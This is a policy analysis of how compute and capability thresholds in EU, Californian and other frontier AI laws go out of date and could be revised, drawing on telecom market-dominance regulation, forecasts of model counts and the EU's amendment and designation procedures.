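# Revising compute and capability thresholds for frontier AI rules: evidence from telecom dominance reviews

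## What AI thresholds and telecom dominance rules do

Several laws put extra duties on the companies that build the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. They identify these companies by a numerical threshold, usually for training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, and California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26. Developers above the threshold must, for example, test their models for dangerous abilities, publish safety documents and report accidents. Most of these duties do not apply to developers below it.

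AI changes quickly, so thresholds need regular revision, and AI regulators have hardly begun to do that. Telecom regulators have long done something similar. Since about 1980 in the United States, and later in Europe, they have repeatedly decided which telephone companies were strong enough in their markets to need heavier rules than their competitors. Those proceedings left a long record of how regulators revise a threshold when the affected firms take part.

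### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines the term slightly more broadly, as any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers. A FLOP count measures the total work done, not speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares it to the distance a car has travelled.

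A rough calculation takes one line. A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts. It learns from text cut into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. For each token the computer first runs the text through the model to get a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (one multiplication, one addition). Then it works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. So:

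training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. That gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the EU's line and a bit over a third of California's. With the same amount of text, a model would reach the EU line at about 110 billion parameters and the Californian one at about 1.1 trillion. (In some designs only part of the model is active for each token, and then only the active parameters count.)

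The other way to calculate the figure is from the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Training the 400-billion-parameter model would therefore take 10,000 of them about 19 weeks, and longer in practice, because chips in a real training run operate well below their rated speed.

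There is no agreed standard for which computing to count toward a threshold. After the main training run (pre-training), developers fine-tune the model on narrower data and train it further with feedback. Heim and Koessler wanted the law to count only pre-training. They found that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Fine-tuning is also done many times, often by other companies. But a recital of the AI Act counts everything done to improve the model before release, including the computing used to generate artificial training data, and California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In Europe, the choice of what to count could decide whether the duties apply to a model at 9.5 × 10^24, though it makes little difference for one at 3.6 × 10^25.

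### Why legislators start from compute

Compute appeals to legislators mostly for practical reasons. Developers can count it, and they know the total before training ends. A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on chips calculates the number of operations in advance to plan its budget, and the recitals of the AI Act rely on this planning, as Pinsent Masons point out. A duty can then begin while the model is still in training, when theft of the half-finished model might already do harm. Capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, calls this the problem of determination time. A state can hardly expect a developer to have handled training data carefully if the developer learns only after release that the law applied.

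Compute is also hard to manipulate, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas a company might lower its score on a particular test without giving up much. Outsiders have some chance of checking compute use, since the firms that rent out computing power can see how much a customer used without looking at the customer's code or data. Bommasani and colleagues think outside checks matter a good deal, because under earlier AI policy in New York, companies decided for themselves whether a rule covered them, and very few concluded that it did.

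Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental at 2024 prices and counting only the final training run. At those prices, a compute threshold excludes most universities and small firms without a list of exemptions.

Legislators are worried about harm, and compute is connected to harm in three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, the technical measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to mean greater ability at real tasks, and greater ability tends to mean greater risk. Researchers have measured the first step closely, and it is fairly smooth. The second is rougher. Versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the tests, since marking answers simply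 right or wrong hides gradual improvement, but a regulator may also care whether answers are right or wrong. The third step depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals, banks or power companies would cope if they did.

Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, accept all this and call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They think the threshold should work as a first filter, a simple way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and that the closer look should then determine which safeguards a model needs. Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of compute and say that nobody should use it alone, but they also think it works best as a first screen if legislators use it at all. Some people who commented on their draft thought compute thresholds were necessary and others wanted a firmer dismissal, though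 all of them agreed that the measure has serious flaws.

A filter can work despite some errors, but the errors are not equally serious. If it catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork, whereas a dangerous model that it misses may not be examined at all. This is one reason why people who agree that compute is only a filter can still disagree about where to set the threshold.

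### Compute, capability and revenue

Legislators can also use a capability threshold, a level of tested ability at which duties begin, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. This is tied much more closely to the harm than a compute threshold is, but someone has to design a test that others trust, and the result arrives late. So far, companies have set most of the detailed capability thresholds themselves. OpenAI, for example, rates its models' abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement against levels it calls "High" and "Critical" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). California's law builds on this practice by requiring the biggest developers to define and publish such thresholds.

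A revenue threshold looks at the company and ignores the model. It is easy to check against accounts, and it spares firms that could not afford the compliance work. As a guide to danger it is poor. Bommasani and colleagues caution against relying on general measures of company size, and they cite DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models had a very large influence. The same kind of measure can also sweep in a huge firm from another industry that is only trying AI out. (They discuss a further type, based on how many people use a model, which has the drawback that the figure exists only after release.)

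The laws in force combine different kinds of threshold. In California, compute determines whether a developer is covered, and revenue determines how heavy its duties are. The EU's AI Act places the heaviest duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page makes "high impact capabilities" the legal test for that class. A model that passes 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider may also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's 10^26 threshold, by contrast, is a bright-line test. Any model above it is a frontier model, and a developer can dispute only the compute count.

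### What begins at each line

In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider must then evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission can also restrict or recall a model.

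California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Rijo reports that New York now uses the same two thresholds, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes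 an Illinois statute that follows the same pattern as California's.

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the first legal instrument anywhere to apply a compute threshold. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the US government, explain how they were protecting the models from theft, and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025.

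### Asymmetric regulation in telecom

Telecom regulators faced the problem of unequal duties when they let competitors into markets that a single telephone company had run. In a town where one firm owns the wire into every house, a newcomer can win customers only if that firm agrees to connect their calls, and perhaps to rent out some of its wires. The firm has strong reason to refuse, or to charge a price that makes the newcomer's business unviable. General competition law could eventually deal with this, but the newcomer may have closed by then.

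Regulators placed heavier legal duties on firms with market power than on firms that sold the same service without it, an approach economists call asymmetric regulation. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classified a company as a dominant carrier if it had the power to control prices. A dominant carrier had to file its prices with the FCC in advance, with evidence to justify them, and the FCC could limit what it charged. Smaller rivals were exempt from most of these requirements because they were expected to lose their customers if they overcharged. Separately, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required incumbent local companies, the former monopolies, to lease parts of their networks to competitors at rates based on cost.

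Under European telecom law, a national regulator decides whether any company in a particular market has significant market power (SMP), meaning enough economic strength to act largely without regard to competitors and customers. If one does, the regulator can order it to publish its terms, give rivals access to its network, treat them equally or charge them cost-based prices. Companies without SMP in that market are not subject to these orders.

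The light treatment of the rivals was deliberate. Filing prices costs money, which burdens a small entrant more than a former monopoly. If every firm must announce its prices in advance, each can also see what the others plan to charge, which may weaken price competition.

### Deciding where the line lies

AI rules and telecom dominance rules both set a threshold above which firms face heavier duties. Someone has to decide from time to time whether the threshold is still in the right place, and firms near it stand to gain or lose money from the decision. European telecom regulators repeat their market reviews at intervals. In AI, the European Commission must amend its thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary, and a Californian state department must advise the legislature on the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

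The comparison has limits. A finding of dominance concerns one company in one market and rests on a judgement about evidence, while a compute threshold sorts every developer in the world by a single figure. Telecom rules also protect competition, whereas AI rules are meant mainly to prevent accidents and misuse. Because compute is only a proxy for those risks, while market power is itself the telecom regulator's concern, a compute threshold is probably easier to apply than a dominance test but also easier to get wrong.

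Industry lobbying is already influencing AI thresholds. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that California's bill came out weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's legislature soon amended its own statute. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, which left fewer companies under the heaviest duties, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make as it puts its law into effect.

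Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated firms, or some of them, instead of the public. Information asymmetry means that a firm knows facts the regulator needs but doesn't have, such as what a telephone line costs to run or what an unreleased model can do. Information asymmetry makes capture easier, because a regulator who depends on a company for the facts will find it hard to resist the company's interpretation of them.

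If an official or a legislature can move a threshold, the companies on either side will spend money to influence where it is set. A legislature could avoid this by fixing the threshold permanently, but it would soon cover a very different group of companies from the one legislators had in mind. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, and Crowell & Moring cite a projection of more than 200 by 2030.

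## How a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

The projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by 2030 is based on developers training ever larger models while the threshold stays fixed. Developers are also learning to achieve the same capability with less compute, so models well below the threshold come to match older ones above it. Both trends add to threshold drift, the growing gap between the models legislators meant a fixed threshold to cover and those it actually covers. Larger training runs are a reason to raise the threshold, while the drop in compute needed for a given capability is a reason to lower it.

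### Which way to move the number

Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor g each year. A legislator who wants to keep covering only the leading developers must raise the threshold at the same pace. If it starts at T, then after t years it should be:

T × g^t

Now suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor a each year. A legislator who wants to keep covering every model with that capability must lower the threshold to:

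T ÷ a^t

The first rate is fairly well known. Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models. In November 2026, its statistics page *Trends in AI* put g at 5, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, based on leading language models since 2020.

Estimates of a vary far more. The usual figure, about 3, comes from a 2024 study by researchers at Epoch, MIT and Northeastern University. According to MIT CSAIL, they found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. Anson Ho, a lead author of the study, has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), his best guess is about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

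Starting from California's 10^26, these rates give:

| Years from now | To keep covering only the leaders (g = 5) | To keep covering the same capability (a = 3) | To keep covering the same capability (a = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^29 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 10^21 |

For the EU's 10^25 threshold, the corrected figures are one-tenth as large. The ratio between the two corrected thresholds after t years is (g × a)^t. With g at 5 and a at 10, they differ by a factor of 50 after one year and 125,000 after three. With a at 3, they still differ by a factor of more than 3,000 after three years.

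A regulator could work out the upward correction with some confidence, since Epoch's interval for g means multiplying the threshold by between 64 and 216 over three years. The downward correction is much less certain. Ho's interval for a means dividing the threshold by between 8 and 125,000 over the same period, which gives a regulator almost no guidance. Ho attributes this wide range to limited data, because developers often keep their compute figures private and models soon get nearly everything right on the tests used to compare them. The estimate also depends on the method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a line through the models that had used the least compute so far to reach each level of ability, and got 16 to 60 for a.

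Algorithmic efficiency may not improve at a single rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using small experiments and a survey of other published work, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from improvements that save more as training runs get larger. In one of their comparisons, which Ho describes, a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at larger scales, developers with little compute gain less from new methods than the leaders do, and a regulator who applied one value of a everywhere would lower the threshold too far.

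The upward correction can overshoot, because g describes the largest training runs, and these do not always produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. A threshold that started at GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 in March 2023 and rose fivefold a year would have reached about 1.2 × 10^27 by September 2025. That is more than twice the largest training run Epoch knows of, so the threshold would have covered no known model. This example is harsh because GPT-4 was unusually large for its time. Growth may also slow, since Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to longer training runs, and developers can't keep lengthening them indefinitely.

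Lowering the threshold creates a different problem, because a compute count can't distinguish an old, inefficient model from a new, efficient one trained with the same amount of compute. The 10^26 figure dates from October 2023, so with a = 10 it should have fallen to 10^23 by now. Epoch counted at least 324 models above that level in spring 2025, including GPT-3, which is now six years old and used roughly 3 × 10^23.

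Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. Raising it would suit officials who want to see new and untested abilities early, since those abilities have tended to appear first in very large models. Fear that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen is a reason to lower it, because that help is just as dangerous when it comes from a cheap model. The cut could perhaps be less than the full amount if vaccines and other defences improve in the meantime. Sparing small firms also calls for an increase, but a slower one. Epoch finds that AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. If rental prices follow, the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for 10^26 operations would fall to about $9.5 million in five years. The threshold would then have to rise about sevenfold to keep excluding the same firms, compared with about 3,000-fold to keep up with the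 leaders.

Existing laws don't settle whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out, and this implies a rising threshold. But the Act also lists better algorithms as a reason to amend the threshold, which taken alone implies a falling one. California's law uses the word "frontier" but defines catastrophic risk by deaths and billion-dollar damage, which older capabilities can cause as well as new ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues advised raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically, which makes sense if the aim is to keep pace with the most advanced models. Until legislators say whether that is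 the aim, regulators can't use better measurements of g and a to decide which way to move the threshold.

### How many models the thresholds cover

If nobody changes the thresholds, the number of models above them will grow quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly. They took Epoch's database of notable models and looked at how training compute had been spread across large and small models from 2017 to 2023. They then projected that distribution forward to 2028 under a range of scenarios and counted the models that landed above each threshold. The forecast therefore assumes that future developers will divide their compute among large and small models much as past ones did. (Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold defined relative to the largest run so far, which caught a steadier number each year.)

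Epoch AI published its own projection the following month in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It first estimated the compute of the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of training runs. It then estimated how many notable models developers would release that year and how close their compute would come to that of the largest run. The middle scenario continues past trends and ends in 2030 with a $200 billion computing cluster. In the low scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion after disappointing progress, and in the high one it reaches about $1 trillion. Epoch lowered the investment figures in the middle and high scenarios after finding that its first versions needed an implausible amount of electricity.

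| Forecast | Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | – | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

The two forecasts nearly agree for the end of this year, but this is less reassuring because both teams relied on the same database. Epoch's forecast grows faster after this year. Interpolating smoothly between its two middle figures gives about 118 at the end of 2028, which is well above Kumar and Manning's median but inside their range.

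Either forecast is hard to check against real models. Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 entries. Another 22 models are probably below that level, but Epoch can't rule them out. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch labels the Opus 4 estimate speculative. Grok 4 came later, at about 5 × 10^26, and in September 2026 it was still the largest run Epoch knew of. Developers have very likely done larger runs since. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an outsider's guess of around 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest 2026 models.

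Most of the compute figures on the list are also estimates. Epoch rates its figures for 9 of the 33 models as high-precision. It estimated many of the others from test scores, using models with known compute as a guide. When its researchers tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors this large can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. In one trial, the method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but the model had used 7.9 × 10^24, just under the EU line.

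The number of models is also a poor guide to how many companies face the duties. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Epoch counts training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it are one entry. A regulator that counted each released variant separately would have more models to supervise. Two hundred models in 2030 might mean a few dozen companies, or many more if training at this scale becomes routine. It seems to be becoming routine at the lower threshold. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month, and expected another site to be able to do so over 225 times a month by the end of 2027.

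### Capable models below the threshold

Counting models above a threshold leaves out those that reach the same ability with less compute. One of the oldest ways to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the ability of the language model it copied with 3% of the training compute. Distillation requires an existing large model, so it spreads abilities more than it creates them. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but Epoch asks whether the total should also include the compute that trained the larger model. New York's original statute expressly covered distilled models, but according to the Center for Data Innovation, the March 2026 amendments removed that provision.

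Reinforcement learning has changed the relation between compute and ability in the most advanced models. After pre-training, a developer gives the model problems to attempt and adjusts it to favour reasoning that led to good answers. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch, most language models used around 100 times more compute in pre-training than in everything afterwards. New reinforcement learning techniques then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Epoch gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to finish. With the new techniques, a developer could match its performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million afterwards.

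OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, such as coding, but Epoch thinks it very likely used less training compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used roughly 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If these estimates are right, one of the best models in the world in August 2025 was below California's threshold. OpenAI might still have been a frontier developer because of another model, but the duty to publish a transparency report applies only to models above the threshold. Epoch expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, since developers would soon run out of reinforcement learning gains that require little compute and return to larger training runs.

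The remaining gap is the compute that developers and users spend after training. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and a user can also run it many times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked US order accounted for this compute. Ansari suggests that a capability which would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers straight away might need only 10^24 in one that uses much more compute on each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the same trained model can be more or less capable depending on how much compute someone uses to run it. Unlike training compute, this compute must be bought again for every question, so the expense probably limits casual misuse more than it limits a well-funded group.

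### Whether to keep compute as a trigger

Some critics conclude that legislators should stop using compute to trigger duties. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an April 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball compared AI rules with American banking law, which regulates banks more heavily as they grow. Banks want to grow anyway, so few will stay small to avoid the rules. But compute is a cost that companies already try to cut, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to cut it.

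Ball thought legislators would then face two bad options. If they kept raising the threshold, it would cover only the largest companies, which he believed already tested their models seriously, while smaller ones would soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they left it alone, it would come to cover much of the industry. The drift formulas support this, and a third option, lowering the threshold to follow a capability, would cover even more companies. But Ball was willing to keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs, and California's law consists largely of publishing and reporting duties. His argument therefore counts more against heavier obligations, such as the EU's.

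The best defence of compute thresholds is that the alternatives are expensive. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from autumn 2024, argued that if a law depends only on dangerous abilities, somebody has to test every new model for them. Many startups could not afford that, though OpenAI or Google could, and nearly all of the testing would be on models that nobody seriously suspects. Transformer proposed using compute as a first filter, which does not have to be exact, to decide which models to test, and then using the test results to decide which models to restrict.

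That answers the complaint that compute is a crude measure of risk, but it does less to address the models a filter misses. Transformer relied on the best language models consistently being the ones with the most training compute, a pattern GPT-5 has since broken. How much this matters depends on where the threshold is. The state-of-the-art models that used up to three times GPT-4's compute fall between about 2 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25, so a filter at the EU's threshold catches them but one at California's does not. A threshold that only selects models for a closer look should therefore be fairly low and carry light duties. If crossing the threshold instead brings the full set of obligations, it no longer works as a filter, and raising it to spare companies paperwork makes sense.

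The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. This would deal with distilled and reasoning models directly, but officials would still need some way of knowing which models to test, the problem Transformer raised. As a compromise, Transformer suggested covering models above the compute threshold and any others with similar capabilities, as in earlier drafts of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It admitted that the second part was "a bit of a fudge".

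Few of these writers would rely on compute alone. Ansari concludes that training compute remains useful for initial screening but can't be used to govern what happens after training, and even Ball would keep it for reporting. They disagree about how many dangerous models will stay below the threshold and whether anyone could do anything about them. Because the Commission can designate such models individually, a misplaced threshold does less harm in the EU than in California.

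## Who can change the thresholds in current AI laws

The European Commission can change the EU's 10^25 threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments vote, objects. California's 10^26 threshold changes only if the state legislature passes a bill, although a state department must advise the legislature every year. Neither law sets an expiry date or an adjustment formula for its threshold, so the number stays the same if nobody acts.

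### Amending the EU threshold

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has both the power and the duty to amend the threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act, as published on the Commission's website, requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have improved. The article sets no date for checking whether a change is necessary and leaves that judgement to the Commission. Officials have not described the duty consistently. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) present it as a power, while its *General FAQ* about those guidelines uses the word "must".

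The Commission changes the threshold by adopting a delegated act, a measure that amends details of an EU law under powers granted by that law. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 97* page, it first consults experts chosen by the member states. (A recital in the European Union's *CHAPTER V* adds that its AI Office should talk to scientists, industry and civil society.) The Commission then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend that period by three months, and either can stop the act by objecting. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act takes effect sooner.

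If the Commission adopted an act in early December 2026, the new threshold would normally apply from March 2027, or from June if Parliament or the Council asked for more time.

Blocking a change to the thresholds is fairly hard. Under the EU treaties, Parliament can object only with a majority of all its members, and the Council only with a qualified majority, so a few governments can't block a change on their own. It is even harder for anyone outside the Commission to start a change. Parliament and the Council could rewrite Article 51, but the Commission normally has to propose a new law before they can vote on it.

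Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. Otherwise it runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them objects. The closest thing to a deadline in the procedure is the Commission's report on how it has used the power, which is due at least nine months before the five years end, so by about the start of November 2028. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the largest training runs would by then be more than 20 times bigger than they are now.

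The guidelines also support a rising threshold, because the Commission treats high-impact capabilities as a level that rises as the best models improve. The recital gives some support for the opposite, since under it thresholds should strongly predict a model's capabilities and risks, and cheaper models are becoming more capable.

The legal standard rises automatically, so a fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to it every year. GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, was among the best models in 2023. The Act still presumes that a new model trained with the same amount of compute matches the best models of 2026.

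### Rebutting the presumption

A provider can try to correct this for its own model, but it must make its case in its notification to the Commission and supply the evidence. It can argue either that the model falls short of the most advanced ones or that it matches them but poses no systemic risk.

Suppose a company plans to train a model using 1.2 × 10^25 operations, compared with about 5 × 10^26 for the largest known training run. Under the guidelines, the company should estimate the total number of operations before the main training run starts, so it may have to notify the Commission months before it has a finished model. Much of its evidence at that point will be forecasts, such as test scores predicted from smaller models. The Commission also advises it to describe the model's size, training data and methods, and the tools the model is likely to use.

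Officials consider all this along with how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so this company has a better chance than one at 10^26. It must still present arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, which sounds like a demanding standard for a forecast.

Safeguards don't help the developer at this stage. If a model could assist with a weapon but its developer has trained it to refuse, the Commission regards the risk as present but under control. The developer can rely on the refusals later, when it shows how it is meeting its duties.

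Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. It must also explain the final decision. However, neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for deciding. The duties apply while the Commission decides, so a delay burdens the company more than the Commission.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it tells the company of its decision. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision if it relied on incomplete or misleading information.

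Officials compare a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so a model that was at the frontier in 2025 may have fallen far behind by now and still be subject to the full duties. The Act gives a provider the right to request reassessment only if the European Commission designated its model individually. Providers of models that entered the class through their compute have no such right. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, however, officials may consider new information after the notification, and a decision may set conditions for reviewing the model again.

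Rebuttals could reduce some of the problems caused by an outdated threshold, but each one covers a single model and requires work from both sides. They also do nothing about capable models below the threshold.

### Designating a model below the threshold

In principle, a model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the systemic-risk class whatever its training compute. But the Commission doesn't expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to notify it or follow the extra rules unless it has designated their model. Article 51(3) lets the Commission add benchmarks that could identify such models without a separate decision each time, but it has not yet done so.

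The European Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced ones. The criteria in Annex XIII of the European Union's AI Act include the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Where the compute is unknown, officials can use the cost, duration or energy consumption of training instead. They can also consider how autonomous the model is, which tools it can use and how many people use it. For a small model distilled from a large one, the measures of size would understate its capabilities, so the case for designation would have to rest mostly on its autonomy, tools and number of users. The Commission can also change these criteria by delegated act.

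A designation can start inside the Commission or with a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Most of the experts are academics, and they serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must state the facts and reasons. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires support from at least a simple majority of the members, or 31 experts if the panel is full.

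The Commission may then investigate, after informing the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists demanding documents and running its own evaluations among the Commission's powers. But the Commission does not have to use these powers, and the panel can't designate a model itself.

The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it needs detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. It could also go to court. If a company passes the 10^25 threshold and fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can fine it and backdate the designation to when the model met the legal test.

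The European Commission's own pages don't support at least one website's claim that it has already designated a model because of its capabilities. No designated model appears in the Commission's answers to common questions or on its page about the scientific panel, which was updated on 5 November 2026 and also reports no alert. The panel has worked on related matters, including a special meeting in October on incidents in which people lost control of AI models. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, though it can withhold trade secrets.

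### Changing what counts

The Commission can also alter which models are above the threshold by changing its guidelines on how developers count their compute. Parliament and the Council cannot veto these guidelines. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission enforces the Act according to its own reading.

The counting rules for synthetic training data show how much this can matter. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and uses another 3 × 10^24 to generate training text. If it keeps the text private, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which puts the model above the threshold. But the developer can leave out the compute used to generate the text if the text is publicly accessible, and the model then falls below the threshold. Either way, it doesn't have to count the compute used to train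 the model that wrote the text. In Europe, this settles the question Epoch AI raised about distillation in favour of companies that train their models on the output of larger ones.

The Commission also treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells them under different names. This keeps the number of models down and can also delay the duties. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a release that a provider advertises as new may still have the extra time.

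One compute threshold exists only in the guidelines. The Commission uses 10^23 operations as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose, and so subject to the Act's lighter duties. It proposed a different figure in its public consultation, but changed it after deciding that some of the models it was based on, which academic and non-profit groups had built purely for research, were unrepresentative. The Commission published the guidelines less than three months after opening the consultation.

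Changing the main threshold would also automatically change a limit for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute and the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit is instead a third of the main threshold, currently about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

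### The EU review since 2025

The Commission started collecting evidence well before it could enforce the rules. According to a notice from its in-house research centre (JRC, 2025), a pool of experts worked from September 2024 to June 2025 and produced six reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds.

By that summer a change looked likely. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plan on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher who now sits on the scientific panel, also supported a revision. The Commission could change the threshold by itself, so it preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

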